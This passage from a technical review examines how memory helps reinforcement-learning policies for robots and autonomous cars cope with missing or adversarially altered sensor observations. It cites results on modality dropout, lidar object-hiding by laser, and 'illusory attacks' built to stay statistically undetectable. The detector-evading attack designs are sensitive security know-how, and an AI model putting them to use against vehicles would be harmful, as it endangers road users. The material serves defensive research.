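| | LSTM | 51.2 | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| | State-space | 95.0 | 45.0 | 9.0 |
| Press a handle | Memoryless | 39.3 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| | LSTM | 47.9 | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| | State-space | 82.0 | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| Close a drawer | Memoryless | 63.5 | 54.5 | 37.3 |
| | LSTM | 72.1 | 71.5 | 65.8 |
| | State-space | 54.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

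Memory clearly helped with the drawer. With the plate, all three policies lost about half their success when a fifth of the observations were missing, so the state-space policy was ahead mainly because it was better to begin with. Noronha and Liang write that their method keeps 65 to 80% of its peak performance with half the observations, but on two of these three tasks it kept less than 10%.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) also found that agents with memory did better than agents without it when observations were noisy or dropped out at random. The flickering Atari games described earlier also removed observations at random. Random gaps are usually short. If each observation has a 50% chance of being lost, the chance of losing the next five in a row is only about 3%. But vibration can also loosen a lidar's connectors and cut off its power or data, as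 *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes. After a lasting failure like that, an agent's memory goes out of date, and even a correct belief about other road users becomes so uncertain that it is little use.

The evidence for driving is thinner. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested a planner that uses its earlier predictions and plans, but only in an open-loop test on recorded traffic. Its planned paths led to a collision in 0.09% of cases with all cameras, 0.22% with only the front view and 1.83% with blank images. A car without images could not really drive with a 2% risk of collision, so the low figure mostly shows that this kind of test is a poor measure of driving blind. No published closed-loop driving test appears to compare memoryless and history-based policies when sensors fail.

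### Training with inputs removed

Engineers often prepare a policy for sensor loss by removing some of its inputs during training. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, did this for a two-armed robot that received camera images, a written instruction and the electric currents in its motors. Their method estimates how much the network relies on each type of input from its attention weights, which determine how strongly each input affects the output. It then blanks the most heavily used type in up to 60% of training examples. It also subtracts a small multiple of

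$$H(p) = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m$$

from the training error, where $p_m$ is the share of attention that goes to input type $m$. This quantity is 1.10 when the three shares are equal and 0.39 when one type gets 90% and the others 5% each, so training favours a more even spread.

In the test, all camera images had a 10% chance of disappearing each time the robot planned a short sequence of movements. If a task takes 20 such sequences, the robot plans at least one of them without images in 88% of attempts. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with working cameras and 2 of 30 when images could disappear. The policy trained with targeted removal succeeded in 15 of 30 trials under both conditions. However, it never closed a zipper with working cameras, while the ordinary policy did so three times in five.

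The policy trained by removing a randomly chosen input succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials, even with every input available. It also lacked the term that spreads attention, so the comparison does not show which of the two changes mattered.

Removing inputs can also train a policy to use its memory. In *SmoLSTM*, Habekost, Kashani and colleagues (2026) argue that a recurrent policy often fails to use its memory because relying on the current image reduces training error fastest. They blanked the whole observation in 15% of training steps, so the policy had to use stored information. On simulated tasks that require memory, the policy succeeded in 77.5% of trials, compared with 7.0% when the researchers erased its memory at every step. The drop shows that the policy depended on its memory, but not how much the blanked observations contributed.

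Perception software can benefit from the same kind of training. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes an object detector trained with whole sensors removed. The detector kept 85% of its average precision without cameras and 67% without lidar. The test measured only detection, so it does not show whether a car could drive safely with the remaining sensors.

A policy that has learned to continue without a sensor may also continue when it should stop. Suh and colleagues found that training with black images improved success in some conditions but could increase unintended contact. Some systems therefore use a fixed rule. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes an emergency stop if it loses its motion sensor, its wheel-speed readings or both sources of absolute position. Such a rule works only if the software detects the failure, and Tesla's software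 often failed to do so in the reduced-visibility crashes.

### Memory against an opponent

An attacker may be able to hide an object without breaking the sensor. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed in *You Can't See Me* (2022) that laser light aimed at a lidar can make a car's software lose the measurements of a real obstacle. The attack was invisible to people and worked against three widely used obstacle detectors.

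*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether memory protects a policy when an opponent can alter its observations. The opponent was a second network that could change each reading slightly and was rewarded for reducing the policy's reward. Some policies had also been trained against such an opponent. The table shows each policy's lowest average reward across six kinds of attack, for four simulated bodies.

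| Body | Memoryless | Recurrent | Memoryless, trained with opponent | Recurrent, trained with opponent | Recurrent, with opponent and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Without an attack, the first two policies earned between 2,785 and 7,117. Under attack, a recurrent memory alone gave almost no protection, and some bodies moved backwards. Memory helped more when the policy had trained against an opponent. Smoothing penalises a policy for changing its action a lot when a reading changes slightly. On the last two bodies, a memoryless policy trained with smoothing but no opponent earned 2,511 and 3,028, more than the recurrent policy trained with an opponent but no smoothing. Much of the weakness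 on those two bodies came from oversensitive networks, which memory does not fix.

Memory can work very well against an opponent whose strategy is fixed and known, because such an opponent acts like a sensor with known error rates. In a small grid world, an opponent that shifted the agent's reported position by one square repeatedly drove the ordinary best policy into a trap. Zhang and colleagues treated the problem as a POMDP and computed a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

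An opponent can have a memory too. Kaplowitz and colleagues computed the best strategies for both sides in part of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent's expected reward was 0.857 without an attack, 0.759 when neither side had a memory and 0.817 when both did. Giving both sides a memory therefore reduced the loss from the attack by about three fifths.

In another game, which they designed, the agent's reward fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained a memory. Memory lets the opponent adapt its false reports to the agent's last move, whereas before it had to use the same ones whatever the agent had done. The agent's own memory can't hurt it, because the agent can ignore it, but the opponent can gain more from memory than the agent does.

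### Deception that fits the history

A memory can expose a pedestrian who vanishes in the middle of an open road, because people do not do that. It cannot expose a false observation that is consistent with everything before it. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied opponents that exploit this. Let $\rho$ be the probabilities of all the histories that the victim would normally observe, and $\rho_\nu$ the probabilities under an attack $\nu$. The opponent minimises the victim's expected reward subject to

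$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \rho_\nu) \le \varepsilon ,$$

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If $\varepsilon = 0$, no test on the victim's history can do better than guessing.

Their smallest example has two possible starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim earns 1 on average if it observes the true state. An opponent that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then observes the first state twice as often as it should. The undetectable version always gives a false report in the first state and does so half the time in the second. The victim then observes the first state with probability

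$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

exactly as it would without an attack. It earns 1/6 on average, so the opponent gives up a little damage in return for staying hidden.

At the crossing where one visit in ten involves a pedestrian, an undetectable attack would hide every real pedestrian and show a false one on one in nine of the visits when the crossing is empty. A simpler attack that only hides people would still be slow to detect from how often pedestrians appear. The car would have to see no pedestrians on 29 visits in a row before the chance of that happening without an attack fell below 5%, and by then it would have met about three real pedestrians.

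Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks on four simulated control tasks. A detector set to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal runs caught nearly all attacks of earlier types but very few illusory attacks. Ten people watched videos of two of the tasks and found runs with illusory attacks suspicious about as often as normal runs, though ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to camera images, including those from a driving simulator. One attack removes pedestrians but keeps the rest of the true scene, while the other replaces the whole view with an imagined drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. The researchers tested two defences that use the last four observations to reconstruct the true image. The table shows the average reward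 when the attack was active at every step.

| Defence | Driving: altered scene | Driving: imagined sequence | Freeway: altered scene | Freeway: imagined sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| DP-DQN | 18.8 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | 20.8 | 6.2 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Without an attack, the undefended policy earned 40.3 in the driving simulator and 34.1 in Freeway. The defences recovered part of the loss when the attack altered the true scene, because an object's sudden disappearance does not quite fit the earlier observations. In the driving simulator, the defences recovered nothing when the attack showed the policy an imagined drive. The attackers were unusually powerful because they knew the policy, its defences and the true state at every moment. The scores measure reward, not collisions.

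### A source the opponent does not control

The observations in an imagined drive are consistent with each other but don't match the real road. Sun and colleagues note that a single true observation would expose the drive as false, if it came before the harm was done. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that better software may not be enough and that designers need to protect the sensors and their connections.

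The same sensor can sometimes provide a second source of evidence. A solid object blocks a lidar's beams and leaves an empty shadow behind it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) uses these shadows to find objects the detector missed. An attacker would have to fake the shadow as well as hide the object.

Using several sensors helps only to the extent that their failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in ten, and both report an empty crossing. If their errors are independent, the chance of a pedestrian falls from 10% to about 0.11%. If an opponent controls the lidar, only the camera's report is informative, and the chance is 1.1%. If the opponent controls both, it stays at 10%. With the penalties assumed earlier, a car should slow down when the risk exceeds 0.2%, so a car that wrongly treats both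 reports as reliable and independent would keep its speed when it should slow down. The worst-case planners have the same weakness, because they rule out hazards in any area that the sensors report as empty.

When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the car may have no way to determine which. The cautious response is to treat the disputed area as hidden and slow down. An attacker could exploit this rule by creating disagreements to make the car stop. Stopping is usually a nuisance on a city street but can be dangerous on a motorway.
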